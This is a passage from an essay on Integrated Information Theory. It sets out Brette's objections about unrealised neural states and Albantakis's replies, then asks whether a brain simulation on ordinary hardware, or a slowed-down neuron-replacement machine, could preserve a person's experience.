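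The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to this reliance on unrealised states in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. According to Tononi, someone who looks at a grey picture experiences it as grey partly because their colour neurons are silent but could have fired. If an injury had destroyed those neurons, the person would not experience colour at all, not even its absence. Brette asks what happens if a cooling device silences the neurons instead. They could fire again if the device broke down, so whether the person experiences colour now seems to depend on whether the device might fail later.

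Larissa Albantakis, who helped to develop the theory, replied in the comments that only present conditions matter. While the neurons are cold, nothing else in the brain can make them fire, so the person has no experience of colour, even if the device might fail. This answers the refrigerator problem. But the theory still implies that a person with silent neurons and a person with cooled neurons have different experiences because of what their neurons could have done. In both cases the neurons do nothing, and Brette points out that the reason for their silence leaves no trace in the person.

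Brette also argues that a state is informative only to someone who knows what the alternatives were, and that a system may know nothing about states it has never been in. Albantakis answers that the theory does not require such knowledge. A device is an AND gate because of how it would respond to each possible input, including inputs it has never received. This is a fair reply about what makes something an AND gate, but it does not explain why a response that never happens should affect what an experience is like.

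### The substitution level as a question about hardware

Supporters of integrated information theory deny that an ordinary computer could share a person's experience by simulating their brain. To measure the computer's φₛ, one would have to intervene on its physical parts, such as transistors and memory cells. The cells that store the voltage of one simulated neuron have no effect on those of another until the processor reads them. The computer therefore has a very different causal structure from the brain, however accurate its program is. Shortening the time step from a millisecond to a billionth of a second would not change this, because the transistors would still affect one another in the same way.

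A functionalist might suggest describing the computer at a coarser grain. If we treat all the cells that store one neuron's values as one unit, and the 100,000 clock cycles in a time step as one interval, the computer's units seem to affect one another just as neurons do. But *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* requires each unit to be more integrated than any of its own parts, since otherwise one could "make something out of nothing". A set of stored numbers is unlikely to meet this condition. All the simulated neurons also depend on the same processor, so they are not separate physical units. These objections rule out the suggestion only for someone who already accepts the theory's rules about what counts as a unit.

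The theory also implies that experience would fade or disappear unnoticed if such a computer gradually replaced a brain, which Chalmers finds implausible. The theory's supporters accept this because they do not think behaviour or computation determines experience.

According to Marchal, the patient needs to know how much detail the doctor's model includes. Under integrated information theory, or Bennett's requirement that the ingredients of an experience occur together, the patient needs to know how the machine physically works. Even a simulation of every molecule in the brain could fail to preserve the patient's consciousness if it ran on an ordinary computer. A machine with a separate physical device for each neuron might preserve it with much less detail, if those devices affected one another as neurons do.

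Such a machine would not have to run at the brain's speed. If every device in it took a thousand times as long to respond, the probabilities that held over 30 milliseconds would hold over 30 seconds. The calculation of φₛ uses those probabilities, not the number of seconds, so the machine should have the same experiences, each lasting a thousand times as long. But if the doctor froze the devices so that none could affect another, the patient would have no experience until the devices started again.
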